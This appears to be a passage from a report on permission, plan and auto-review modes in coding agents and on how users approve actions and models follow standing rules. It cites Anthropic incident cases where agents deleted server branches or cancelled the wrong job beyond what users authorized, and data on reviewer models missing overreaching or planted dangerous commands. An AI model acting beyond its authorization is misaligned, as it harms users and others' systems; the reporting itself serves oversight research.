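A team can run the missing experiment on a small scale. It can pick five past requests with a clear scope, restore the code to its state before each one, and run each request several times with the scope rule and several times without it. For each run, it can record any files the agent changed unnecessarily and any necessary changes it left out. If the rule makes no difference to either, the team can delete it, or move the limit into a permission rule if it concerns particular folders.

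## Permission and planning modes in agents

A permission rule covers one kind of action, such as edits in a particular folder. A permission mode covers whatever the rules leave out.

### How a mode handles an action

Suppose a coding agent has finished a change and tries to publish it with the command `git push`. Claude Code checks the user's rules first. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a matching deny rule blocks the command in every mode. A matching ask rule brings up a prompt even in bypass mode, which skips nearly all other checks. If neither kind of rule matches, the outcome depends on the mode:

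- In bypass mode, the push runs.
- In auto mode, a second model, the reviewer, approves or blocks the push unless an allow rule already covers it.
- In Manual mode, Claude Code looks for an allow rule and asks the user if there isn't one.
- In `dontAsk` mode, which is meant for unattended scripts, Claude Code also looks for an allow rule but refuses the push if there isn't one.

After a refusal, the agent finds out that the push failed and can finish the task without it or try something else.

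Claude Code has a separate tool that lets the agent ask the user questions. In an interactive session, this tool still works in bypass mode, so an agent with almost unlimited permissions can stop to ask what the user meant. The `dontAsk` mode blocks the tool, which removes clarifying questions along with permission prompts.

### Claude Code's interactive modes

The table describes the five modes for interactive work, based on Anthropic's documentation from September and November 2026.

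| Mode | What runs without the user's approval | When Claude Code consults the user | What the mode leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files and running read-only commands | Before most file edits, shell commands and network access | What the request covers, which edits to propose, whether to ask about an ambiguity |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and basic file commands inside the project folder | Before other commands, and before changes outside that folder | The same, plus which project files to change |
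| Plan | Reading and exploring; edits stay blocked | When the plan is ready, and before some commands if auto mode is unavailable | What the plan covers, and whether to ask questions first |
| Auto | Reading, edits inside the project folder, and other actions that the reviewer approves | When an ask rule applies, after repeated blocks, and in a few special cases | What the request covers, what to assume, and what to try after a block |
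| Bypass | Nearly everything | When an ask rule applies, and before some dangerous deletions, such as the user's home folder | The same, plus whether an action is safe |

These modes don't form a simple scale from cautious to permissive. In accept-edits mode, an agent told to tidy the project can delete files without a prompt, because the basic file commands the mode allows include `rm`. Auto mode sends that command to the reviewer, which by default blocks irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Anthropic recommends accept-edits mode to people who would rather look over changes afterwards. That works well for edited text, but less well for a deleted file that has no copy in the project's history.

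A user can't change the mode by asking for it in the conversation. If a programmer types "switch to Manual mode", the agent may try to check in more often, but Claude Code keeps applying the old mode. In a terminal, the programmer has to press Shift+Tab and can confirm the change in the status bar.

### Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor

Other coding agents offer similar modes, though their names can be misleading. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in Codex. A sandbox, enforced by the operating system, limits which files and network resources the agent's commands can reach, and an approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. A user can combine a read-only sandbox with the approval policy `never`, in which case Codex never interrupts the user but also can't change any files.

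The table compares the main choices in Codex with those in two editor-based tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot in Microsoft's VS Code. Its sources are OpenAI's *权限* (the Chinese edition of its permissions page), from September 2026, and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* and Cursor's *Run Modes*, both from November.

| | Codex | GitHub Copilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves | **Ask for approval:** edits and routine commands run inside the project; Codex asks before using the internet or going outside it | **Manual permissions:** Copilot asks about any action that its approval settings don't already allow | **Allowlist:** actions on the user's list run; sandboxed commands can run too, if the user turns sandboxing on |
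| A model reviews | **Auto-review:** the same limits, but a reviewer handles requests to go beyond them | **Assisted permissions:** a model assesses each tool call | **Auto-review:** listed calls run, other commands run in a sandbox if possible, and the reviewer handles the rest |
| Nobody reviews | **Full access** | **Allow all** | **Run Everything** |

In Codex's "Ask for approval" mode, the agent can edit the login test without a prompt because the test is inside the project. A programmer used to Claude Code's Manual mode might not expect this. Codex's mode is closer to Claude Code's accept-edits mode, but more permissive with routine commands. The nearest equivalent to Manual is the read-only mode described in OpenAI's June 2026 documentation, in which Codex needs approval for every edit.

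The tools also differ in what happens when the reviewer rejects an action. Copilot asks the user. Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent, which usually looks for another approach. Cursor's agent can also try a different approach, but if it still judges the action appropriate, Cursor prompts the user.

In May 2026, Cursor deprecated "Ask Every Time", a mode that asks about every action. It no longer offers the mode to new users and tells users to choose Allowlist with an empty list instead. Users of its Auto-review mode can give the reviewer instructions in plain English, such as requiring approval for every command for Amazon's cloud service. These instructions make the reviewer more likely to block an action but don't guarantee it. Cursor warns that the reviewer can make mistakes and recommends Allowlist for people who want predictable behavior.

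Copilot separates approval from clarifying questions more clearly than the other tools do, so users can turn off permission prompts and still be asked questions. The "Allow all" setting removes the prompts. It appears to have been called Bypass Approvals before, and Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* says that under Bypass Approvals the agent still stopped when a question blocked its work. Autopilot, which users select from a different menu, approves every action and also answers the agent's questions automatically.

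Where the agent runs can matter more than the chosen mode. Copilot sessions that work in a separate copy of the project always use "Allow all". Cursor's cloud agents never ask for approval, since each has a machine to itself. Claude Code's cloud sessions allow file edits in every mode and don't offer Manual mode.

### Why a mode doesn't settle the interpretation

A permission mode applies to an agent's actions, but the agent interprets the request before it acts. Suppose the programmer in Manual mode writes "Fix the login test", and the agent takes this as a reason to modernize the whole test file. It proposes a new helper function, then new variable names, then a different way of loading the form. The programmer can keep these edits out of the project, but has to refuse each one separately and can't tell from the first how many will follow.

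An agent with wide permissions may still read the same request narrowly. In bypass mode, it could change one word in the login test and stop, either because the model tends to read requests literally or because a rules file prohibits changes to other code. The programmer would see no permission prompts and get no unwanted edits.

Some developers combine full permissions with careful agreement on the task. Ronacher (2025) lets Claude Code run with all permissions, but first has the agent ask clarifying questions and works with it on a handoff, a text file that describes the job. Ronacher arrived at this approach partly by accident, after avoiding Claude Code's plan mode out of annoyance because it originally didn't inherit the session's permissions and kept asking for approval.

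The model still matters when the controls are the same. OpenAI tested its models on business computer tasks where they could make mistakes such as sharing a dashboard too widely or deleting data. It reports in *GPT‑6 Astra* that Astra caused unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Extra confirmation and automated review further improved both models' results. This is an internal benchmark published on a product page, but it supports treating a model's judgment and the approval controls as separate protections.

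### Plan mode

Plan mode lets the user correct the agent's interpretation of a request before the agent acts on it. In Claude Code, the agent reads files and runs commands to explore the project, then writes a plan. Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan. The user can select the mode with Shift+Tab or put `/plan` in front of a single request.

For the login test, a plan might read: "The form now uses the field name 'email'. Update the login, sign-up and password-reset tests to match." This shows that the agent is treating the rename as deliberate and the request as broad enough to cover three tests. A programmer who approves edits one at a time would have to infer both from the edits. This may be one reason users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, figures reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

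When the plan is ready, Claude Code offers three main choices:

- **Yes, and use auto mode:** the agent starts work, and the reviewer takes over approvals.
- **Yes, manually approve edits:** the agent starts work, but the user approves each edit.
- **No, keep planning:** the user says what to change, and the agent revises the plan.

The user can also press Ctrl+G to open the plan in a text editor and change it directly. A programmer who wants only the login test fixed can delete the other two tests from the plan and then approve it.

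Both "yes" options accept the interpretation and set the permission mode for the work that follows. The second suits someone who likes the plan but wants to see the edits. Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode, but Anthropic warns that pressing it while the approval prompt is open approves the plan. To leave without approving, the user has to press Esc first.

Claude Code doesn't always enforce plan mode's block on edits. If a user starts a terminal session with bypass mode available, the agent still has instructions to plan without editing, but any edit it attempts during planning goes through without a prompt. Users who need the block enforced can start Claude Code without the bypass option.

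Plan mode also can't guarantee a good plan. The agent may leave out an assumption that it didn't identify. If the plan were only "Fix the failing login test by updating its selectors", the programmer would learn nothing about the rename from it. Adding "List what you are assuming and which files you will change" to the request helps. Anthropic doesn't describe any check that later edits match the approved plan, so staying within it appears to depend on the model.

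Codex also has a Plan mode. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends it for complex or ambiguous tasks so that Codex can gather context and ask clarifying questions before implementing anything. Users turn it on with `/plan` or Shift+Tab and set permissions separately with `/permissions`. OpenAI suggests that users with only a rough idea of what they want ask Codex to interview them and challenge their assumptions before it writes code. This can work in any permission mode, like Ronacher's handoff file.

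Planning takes time, and when the task is to fix a misspelled label, reading the plan may take longer than reading the edit. Planning is most useful when a wrong interpretation would affect many files, or when the user couldn't easily tell from a single edit that the agent had misunderstood.

### Auto mode and clarifying questions

Anthropic introduced auto mode for people who want to start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the older default made this impossible because every file write and shell command needed approval. Auto mode removes most of those prompts. The same setting also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

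The two changes suit a user who is away from the computer better than a programmer working at it. Auto mode is the default, so many people will get both changes without choosing them.

Despite the nudge, Claude still asks when the user's prompt, or a skill the agent is using, explicitly relies on a question. A programmer can therefore stay in auto mode and write, "If you can't tell whether the rename was deliberate, ask me before you edit."

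A user can also reduce permission prompts without auto mode. Accept-edits mode removes them for edits in the project, and narrow allow rules remove them for familiar commands, such as the test command. A user can also stay in Manual mode and let shell commands run in a sandbox without approval. Anthropic describes the nudge only for auto mode, although Milco's experience in Manual mode suggests that other instructions may discourage questions too.

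### How auto mode reads authorization

In auto mode, a reviewer decides in place of the user whether the user's words permit an action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the user must have authorized the action, and relevance to the user's goal isn't enough. The reviewer treats any step the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

Anthropic illustrates this with cases adapted from its internal incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, stored on the user's computer, a shared server or both. The agent listed the branches on the server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

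In another case, the user said "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent searched the running jobs, chose the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. The user had asked for a cancellation, but not of that job, which might have belonged to somebody else. An agent can therefore have permission for a type of action but not for a particular target.

The reviewer also treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to make the fix. OpenAI's sample prompt for GPT-6 gives nearly the opposite instruction for "can you...", but it is meant for models that stop too readily. Anthropic wants to keep an agent from taking a risky step because of a casual remark.

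The reviewer sometimes wrongly treats consent to a related task as consent to the action itself, for example by accepting "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

Users can avoid many blocks by naming both the action and its target. "Delete the branches `old-login` and `test-forms` from the server" leaves much less to infer than "clean up old branches". If the reviewer has already blocked an action, the user can approve it in the conversation, but must be specific. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't name the branch that the agent would overwrite. An approval normally covers one action, so a second force-push needs a new approval unless the user said the permission was ongoing. Some blocks remain even if the user specifically approves the action.

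Prohibitions need less precision. If the user says "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer blocks matching actions even where its default rules would allow them. The boundary holds until the user lifts it, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that the condition has been met. The reviewer finds these boundaries by rereading the conversation, so a boundary is lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that set it. A user who needs a guarantee needs a deny rule.

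This strict reading doesn't apply to most of what a coding agent does, because ordinary edits inside the project folder don't go to the reviewer. If the programmer asks "can we fix this?" about the login test, the reviewer would treat that as a question, but the agent can edit the test anyway. If the programmer says "don't touch the other tests", the agent will probably comply, but the reviewer wouldn't see an ordinary edit that broke the instruction. Auto mode limits risky actions, so a user who also wants to limit ordinary edits still needs a scope instruction or a rule that blocks edits to particular files.

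Other companies' reviewers also consider what the user asked for. OpenAI's policy for Codex allows a high-risk action only if the user has sufficiently authorized it. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, Cursor sends its reviewer the user's current request and custom instructions along with the action.

### One request in three modes

Suppose the programmer writes "Fix the login test" and the rename was a mistake, so the right fix is to restore the old field name in the form. But the agent assumes the rename was deliberate and intends to update all three tests, then run them once. No allow rules apply.

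In Manual mode, the agent asks permission to edit the first test. If the programmer approves everything, they answer four prompts, three for the edits and one for the test run, and end up with the wrong fix. A more attentive programmer refuses the first edit and explains that the fault is in the form. They then approve one edit to the form and one test run, which makes three decisions.

If the agent asks about the rename while exploring in plan mode, the programmer answers, then approves a plan to restore the field name. If the agent doesn't ask, its plan proposes changing the tests, and the programmer rejects it with a correction, then approves the revised version. Either way, the programmer makes two decisions if the work continues in auto mode, or four if they approve the edit and the test run by hand.

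In auto mode, the agent updates the three tests without review. The reviewer then checks the command that runs them and probably allows it. Anthropic's list of actions the reviewer blocks by default includes disabling a test that guards authentication, but correcting a field name doesn't disable the test. The programmer makes no decisions, and the three tests pass even though the form is broken.

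| Mode | Decisions | What the user decides | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, approving everything | 4 | Three edits and a test run | Wrong |
| Manual, refusing the first edit | 3 | A correction, an edit and a test run | Right |
| Plan, then auto | 2 | The meaning of the rename, and the plan | Right |
| Plan, then manual approval | 4 | The same, plus an edit and a test run | Right |
| Auto | 0 | Nothing before the work is done | Wrong, unless the user notices afterwards |

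On a larger task, the number of decisions in Manual mode would grow with each edit and command, while the number made before the user approves a plan might hardly change. In Auto mode, the number would stay near zero unless the reviewer kept blocking actions, because Claude Code starts prompting the user again after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The programmer could also stay in auto mode and tell the agent in the original request to ask about the rename. If the agent recognizes that it can't tell whether the rename was deliberate, it asks, and the programmer makes one decision and gets the right repair.

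## How people use permission settings

Manual mode protects the programmer with the login test only if they refuse a wrong edit. But Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and many have set up the tool to show few prompts.

Anthropic published the figures below on August 7, 2026, to support its decision to make auto mode the default.

| Measure | Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
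| Permission prompts approved | 97% | Prompts in Claude Code | Not stated |
| Plans rejected | 39% | Plans that Claude presented for approval | Not stated |
| Wrote a rule allowing shell commands | 49.5% | Active command-line users | June 2026 |
| Used bypass mode, or chose "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | Users | June 2026 |
| Started in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions | June 2026 |

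The last row measures sessions, not people, so a programmer who starts ten sessions a day in bypass mode counts ten times as much as one who starts a single session.

### Why users approve almost everything

A 97% approval rate could mean that users click without reading, or that nearly everything the agent asks to do is harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

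A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether people review prompts carefully, because automated reviewers, which don't get tired, also approve nearly everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that the model reviewing Codex's requests inside OpenAI approves about 99% of them. Cursor's reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it checks, according to *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak). These models see a different mix of actions from a person in Manual mode, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but a careful person could plausibly approve 97% of prompts too.

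Users do push back on some of what Claude Code proposes, rejecting 39% of its plans. However, people who ask for a plan have often decided to review the work in advance, and they also have to choose "No, keep planning" to request a small revision. A difference in attention therefore doesn't fully explain the gap between 3% and 39%.

### The experiment with a planted command

Anthropic ran an experiment that helps separate the two explanations. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

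Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The two sets of decisions overlap as follows:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' judgment to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed level. Fatigue could explain the decline, but it can't be the main reason testers' overall refusal rate was low, since most approved the command even when they had seen few prompts.

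The 97% approval rate would be reassuring if people reliably refused dangerous requests, but the testers in this experiment approved most of them. The experiment doesn't show how many real prompts are dangerous, but it does suggest that most ordinary refusals happen for reasons other than danger. If users refused dangerous commands at the testers' rate and refused nothing else, about 22% of all prompts would have to be dangerous to produce a 3% refusal rate. That seems far too high, so many refusals probably come from people who want the agent to take a different approach.

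The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the planted commands were the kind that auto mode is designed to catch. The results don't extend to harmless-looking mistakes, such as an edit to the login test based on a wrong guess about the rename.

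Auto mode did somewhat worse on real cases. In an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee authorized. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully. The experiment compares it with typical reviewers, most of whom don't review every action carefully.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions from accounts that agreed to share data.

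Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it missed 11% of the planted commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

### Prompts that people can understand

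People caught much more in an experiment that described each action in everyday language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 US adults from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying travel insurance for $12, went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the extra actions.

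This is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, but Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which were for extras, and each prompt stated the data, recipient or amount involved. Programmers often see only a shell command. For example, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

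Among participants who saw every prompt, 30 of 34 allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 7 allowed a public post announcing the trip. Many were probably happy for the agent to check the flight, so an approval can mean that the user welcomes a proactive reading of the request. A count of approvals can't distinguish this from inattention.

Another group in the experiment set standing rules before the day began. For each of four categories, including spending money and deleting things, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group blocked about 40% of all unrequested actions, a smaller share than people who had set no rules. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment ended, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully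 randomized one. But the choices show that people who say they want the agent to ask may still approve most of what it proposes.

Participants in all the groups reported feeling in control, and their ratings did not differ reliably between groups. Feeling in control is apparently a poor indicator of how many unwanted actions a person stops.

### What programmers say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed a larger group. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

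Most participants said their attention depends on the request. About 77% said they check more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If people do this under pressure, a dangerous command should stand out more than it did to Anthropic's testers. However, people tend to overestimate their own diligence, and volunteers for a study about permissions may care more about permissions than most people do.

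The interviews suggest why people who intend to check an assistant's work may not do so. One participant said that with a deadline three hours away, "I'm not going to read anything," and that they would generate the code, test it and ship it if it worked. Another said that clicking something every 10 seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

Salerno and colleagues warn developers of permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may be tired or facing a deadline. A tool that learned from the 97% approval rate might infer that its users want almost no oversight, even though some had just stopped reading the requests.

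### Rules and modes that remove the prompts

Many users prevent the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% had written an allow rule for shell commands. Some of them had allowed only a specific, harmless command, but many had written a rule such as `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any Python program without asking. Since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, Anthropic considers such rules practically equivalent to allowing every shell command.

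Anthropic reports that 43% have these broad rules and another 5% allow all shell commands. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, almost everybody who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, but if they are percentages of rule writers, about a quarter of all users did. Somebody who allows every Python program may think of it as a small convenience, but it removes most of the protection that Manual mode provides.

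Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allow every command that begins with `python`. They don't give a percentage.

The number of approval prompts helps explain these choices. Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1 111 Autopilot Preview* (2026) describes two short tests of GitHub Copilot under its default approval setting, in which the agent stopped 9 and 13 times. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 would have interrupted the user in manual approval mode. The reviewing model rejected 7 of these, so a person would have had to read about 100 requests for each rejection.

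Removing the prompts can lead to damaged files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributes 105 of them partly to failures of user review. Automatic approval played a part in 80 cases and uninformative prompts in 31, with some overlap. The collection contains only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how risky automatic approval is in general.

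Starting a session in bypass mode, as happens in 25% of sessions, isn't necessarily reckless. Some people run the agent on an isolated machine or agree on the task in detail beforehand, as Ronacher does. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment. Anthropic's figures don't separate sessions with these precautions from those in which an agent can reach passwords and production systems.

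### How habits change with experience

People give an agent more freedom as they use it more, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined interactive Claude Code sessions from people who had signed up after September 19, 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

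Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action before it happens, while experienced users watch the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but the most experienced users were also unusual. The study appeared on February 18, 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day since signing up. They may have preferred more autonomy from the start, or worked on harder tasks that needed more correction. Anthropic notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from people gradually discovering the other settings rather than growing to trust the agent.

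Users often seem to interrupt the agent to correct its understanding. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A programmer can stop the agent as it starts to edit the sign-up test and explain that the rename was a mistake, but only if they are watching.

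Claude also stopped on its own. In a separate sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted. The study can't show whether these were the right moments to ask.

A user who turns off approvals can still supervise the agent in other ways. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, about 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, and 52% said they check the finished result. But 40% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring, so users don't always replace one kind of supervision with another as they gain experience.

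### The change of default

Until August 2026, a new Claude Code user started in Manual mode. Anthropic then changed the default in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| August 14 | New Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode. Enterprise plans and access through the API or cloud providers keep the old default for the time being. |
| By early October | Version 2.1.283 extends the new default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider. |
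| October 16 | Scripted runs with no mode set return to Manual mode on third-party providers, on fresh installations, and where the user has turned off telemetry. |
| October 22 | Anthropic announces that auto mode will become the default in most of its Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. |

The October 16 entry comes from Anthropic's release notes. When Claude Code runs in manual mode in a script, there may be nobody to ask, so it refuses actions that need approval unless the developer has provided another way to approve them.

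As of late November, the new default still did not apply to organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Their interactive sessions start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise.

Users who had already saved a different starting mode in their personal settings kept it, according to Anthropic's documentation. On the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, Claude Code shows them a one-time prompt to switch to auto mode and keeps their setting if they decline. Team administrators' existing defaults also stayed in place.

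Users with no saved mode get a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode. They include people who had never thought about permissions and people who liked Manual mode but had no reason to save it because it was already the default. Nothing in their settings distinguishes the two groups, so both start in auto mode until they change it.

People who never open the settings start each session in the vendor's default mode. Before August, such a programmer saw a prompt before Claude edited the login test. Now, even if their preferences haven't changed, the same programmer sees the edit only as it happens or afterwards, and is less likely to get a question about the rename.

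Auto mode is also slightly easier to discover than the way back to Manual mode. In Manual mode, a prompt about a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". A user in auto mode sees few prompts and has to know about the keyboard shortcut or the settings file to switch back.

Cursor made its Auto-review mode the default for new users only, and existing users have to turn it on themselves. People who were happy with the old behavior keep it, but many who would prefer the new mode may never find it. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many existing users have switched.

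Anthropic hasn't published how many people returned to Manual mode after the change, and no independent count seems to exist. A figure for overall use of auto mode wouldn't be a substitute, because it would count both people who prefer the mode and people who haven't looked for another. It would be more useful to know what people chose after working in both modes for a few weeks.

The best available evidence of which permission settings people choose comes from OpenAI. By late April 2026, Auto-review, in which a model reviews the agent's actions, accounted for most of the tokens that employees used in Codex's desktop app. Employees could also choose manual approvals or full access, so this suggests that many of them liked Auto-review. But a few people with long-running tasks can account for a large share of tokens, and OpenAI's staff may not resemble its customers.

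Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes offered for review. Anthropic didn't assign users to auto mode at random, so programmers who already produced more code, or whose work divided easily into small changes, may have been more likely to adopt it. The number of pull requests also doesn't show whether the changes were useful or stayed within the request.

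## How reliably models follow standing instructions

A programmer who rarely sees a permission prompt relies on advisory instructions to guide most of the agent's other behavior, such as whether it asks about the renamed field or leaves the related tests alone.

Suppose the login project's rules file says, "If you can't tell whether a code change was deliberate, ask before editing its test." This rule can fail in five ways:

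1. The agent ignores it on the first request of a session.
2. The agent follows it at first but stops after many turns or a lot of work.
3. The agent overlooks it among many other rules.
4. The agent follows a conflicting instruction instead, such as "Finish without interrupting me."
5. The agent follows it where its purpose doesn't apply, for example by asking about a corrected spelling mistake.

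Researchers have tested all five, but mostly with instructions on form, such as "Put this comment in every function", because a program can check those. Testing an instruction on latitude, such as "Ask only when it matters", requires someone to judge whether a question was worth asking. The results are therefore better evidence of how well models notice and remember a rule than of how sensibly they apply it.

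### One rule at the start of a session

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, took 86 Python tasks from 10 projects that already had rules files. They added one line to the end of each rules file telling the agent to put the comment `# @tracked` directly below the first line of every function it added or changed. A session counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment. Each agent attempted every task three times with each of four wordings of the instruction.

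| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment..." | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| The same, followed by a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| "If you add or modify a Python function, add..." | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| "Never add or modify a Python function without..." | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

The Claude models ran in Claude Code and gpt-oss-120b ran in Qwen Code, where a fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, stayed below 1.5% with every wording. The scoring is strict, since a session with six new functions fails if any one of them lacks the comment. Even so, Opus 5 broke a simple rule in more than a fifth of sessions. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as a literal model, but a literal model can evidently still miss instructions.

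The result for "if" is a problem for rules about latitude, because they usually need a condition. In the experiment, the condition added nothing, since all four wordings required the same comment in the same places. But without its condition, a rule about asking would become a rule to ask every time. A programmer could keep the condition and put the action first: "Ask before editing a test when you can't tell whether the code change was deliberate." Nobody seems to have tested whether this helps. The experiment also used only one sentence per wording, so some of the differences may come from those particular sentences.

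Adding a reason to the instruction didn't improve Opus 5's compliance and reduced Sonnet 5's. Anthropic's advice to explain instructions may still hold for other rules, since a rule about a fixed comment gives the model nothing to generalize.

In real projects, compliance varies much more from rule to rule. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* compared rules files from 268 repositories with 6,541 sets of changes made by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. The study used model-written scripts to check individual rules and obtained results for 2,053. Agents followed the average rule 59.8% of the time, but few rules were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of rules in every relevant set of changes and 37.3% in none. A team that sees agents follow a few rules therefore can't assume much about the others.

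The 59.8% figure is rough. The median rule had only three relevant sets of changes, and in a manual check of 94 scripts, only 71.3% tested their rules correctly. The split between rules that agents always follow and rules they never follow is more reliable, because it also appeared among rules with at least five relevant sets of changes.

Rewriting a neglected rule may help. Cai and colleagues examined 160 rule changes and found that the projects' files had an average compliance of 49.1% before the change and 72.1% after. Developers may have corrected some of those files themselves, so the agents may not be responsible for all of the improvement.

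### After many turns

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested a similar comment rule in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. A program checked every function the agent wrote or changed in two TypeScript projects. The odds that the agent followed the rule fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function.

Odds are the chance of following the rule divided by the chance of breaking it. An agent that starts at 70% compliance has odds of 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.33. After 15 more functions, its odds are 2.33 × 0.944¹⁵, or about 0.98, which is a compliance rate of about 50%.

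The actual decline was less regular. Compliance fell steeply when the agent built an analytics dashboard but showed no overall downward trend when it added a login system. The first omission typically came at the fourth function, well before a session would seem long. McMillan had not predicted the pattern but noticed it during the analysis, so another study needs to confirm it.

Compliance also varied by task. It was 71.3% for the dashboard but 45.1% when the agent reorganized an existing sidebar. This is weak evidence about editing in general, because only the sidebar task mainly involved changing existing code, but it is relevant because most requests like "Fix the login test" are edits.

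Each of McMillan's sessions had a single user request, so they show what happens during long work, not during a long conversation. SEQUOR, a benchmark summarized in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), tests 50-turn conversations. Its instructions govern things such as style, language and format, and a judge model scores compliance. Between the first and last turns, accuracy fell by more than 11% with one instruction in force and by more than 38% with several at once. Replacing an instruction partway through restored accuracy to its original level, but it then declined faster.

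Reminders can help. Kutomanov also describes a 2024 experiment, MMMT-IF, in which users added requirements over as many as 20 turns. Repeating all of them at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22.3 percentage points. The models tested are old, but a programmer late in a long session can easily add "Remember to ask if you can't tell whether a change was deliberate" to the request where it matters.

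Newer models may follow standing instructions more reliably. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra stays more coherent than GPT-5.6 Sol during long tasks and follows instructions better than earlier models, but its developer guide gives no compliance rates.

### Among many other instructions

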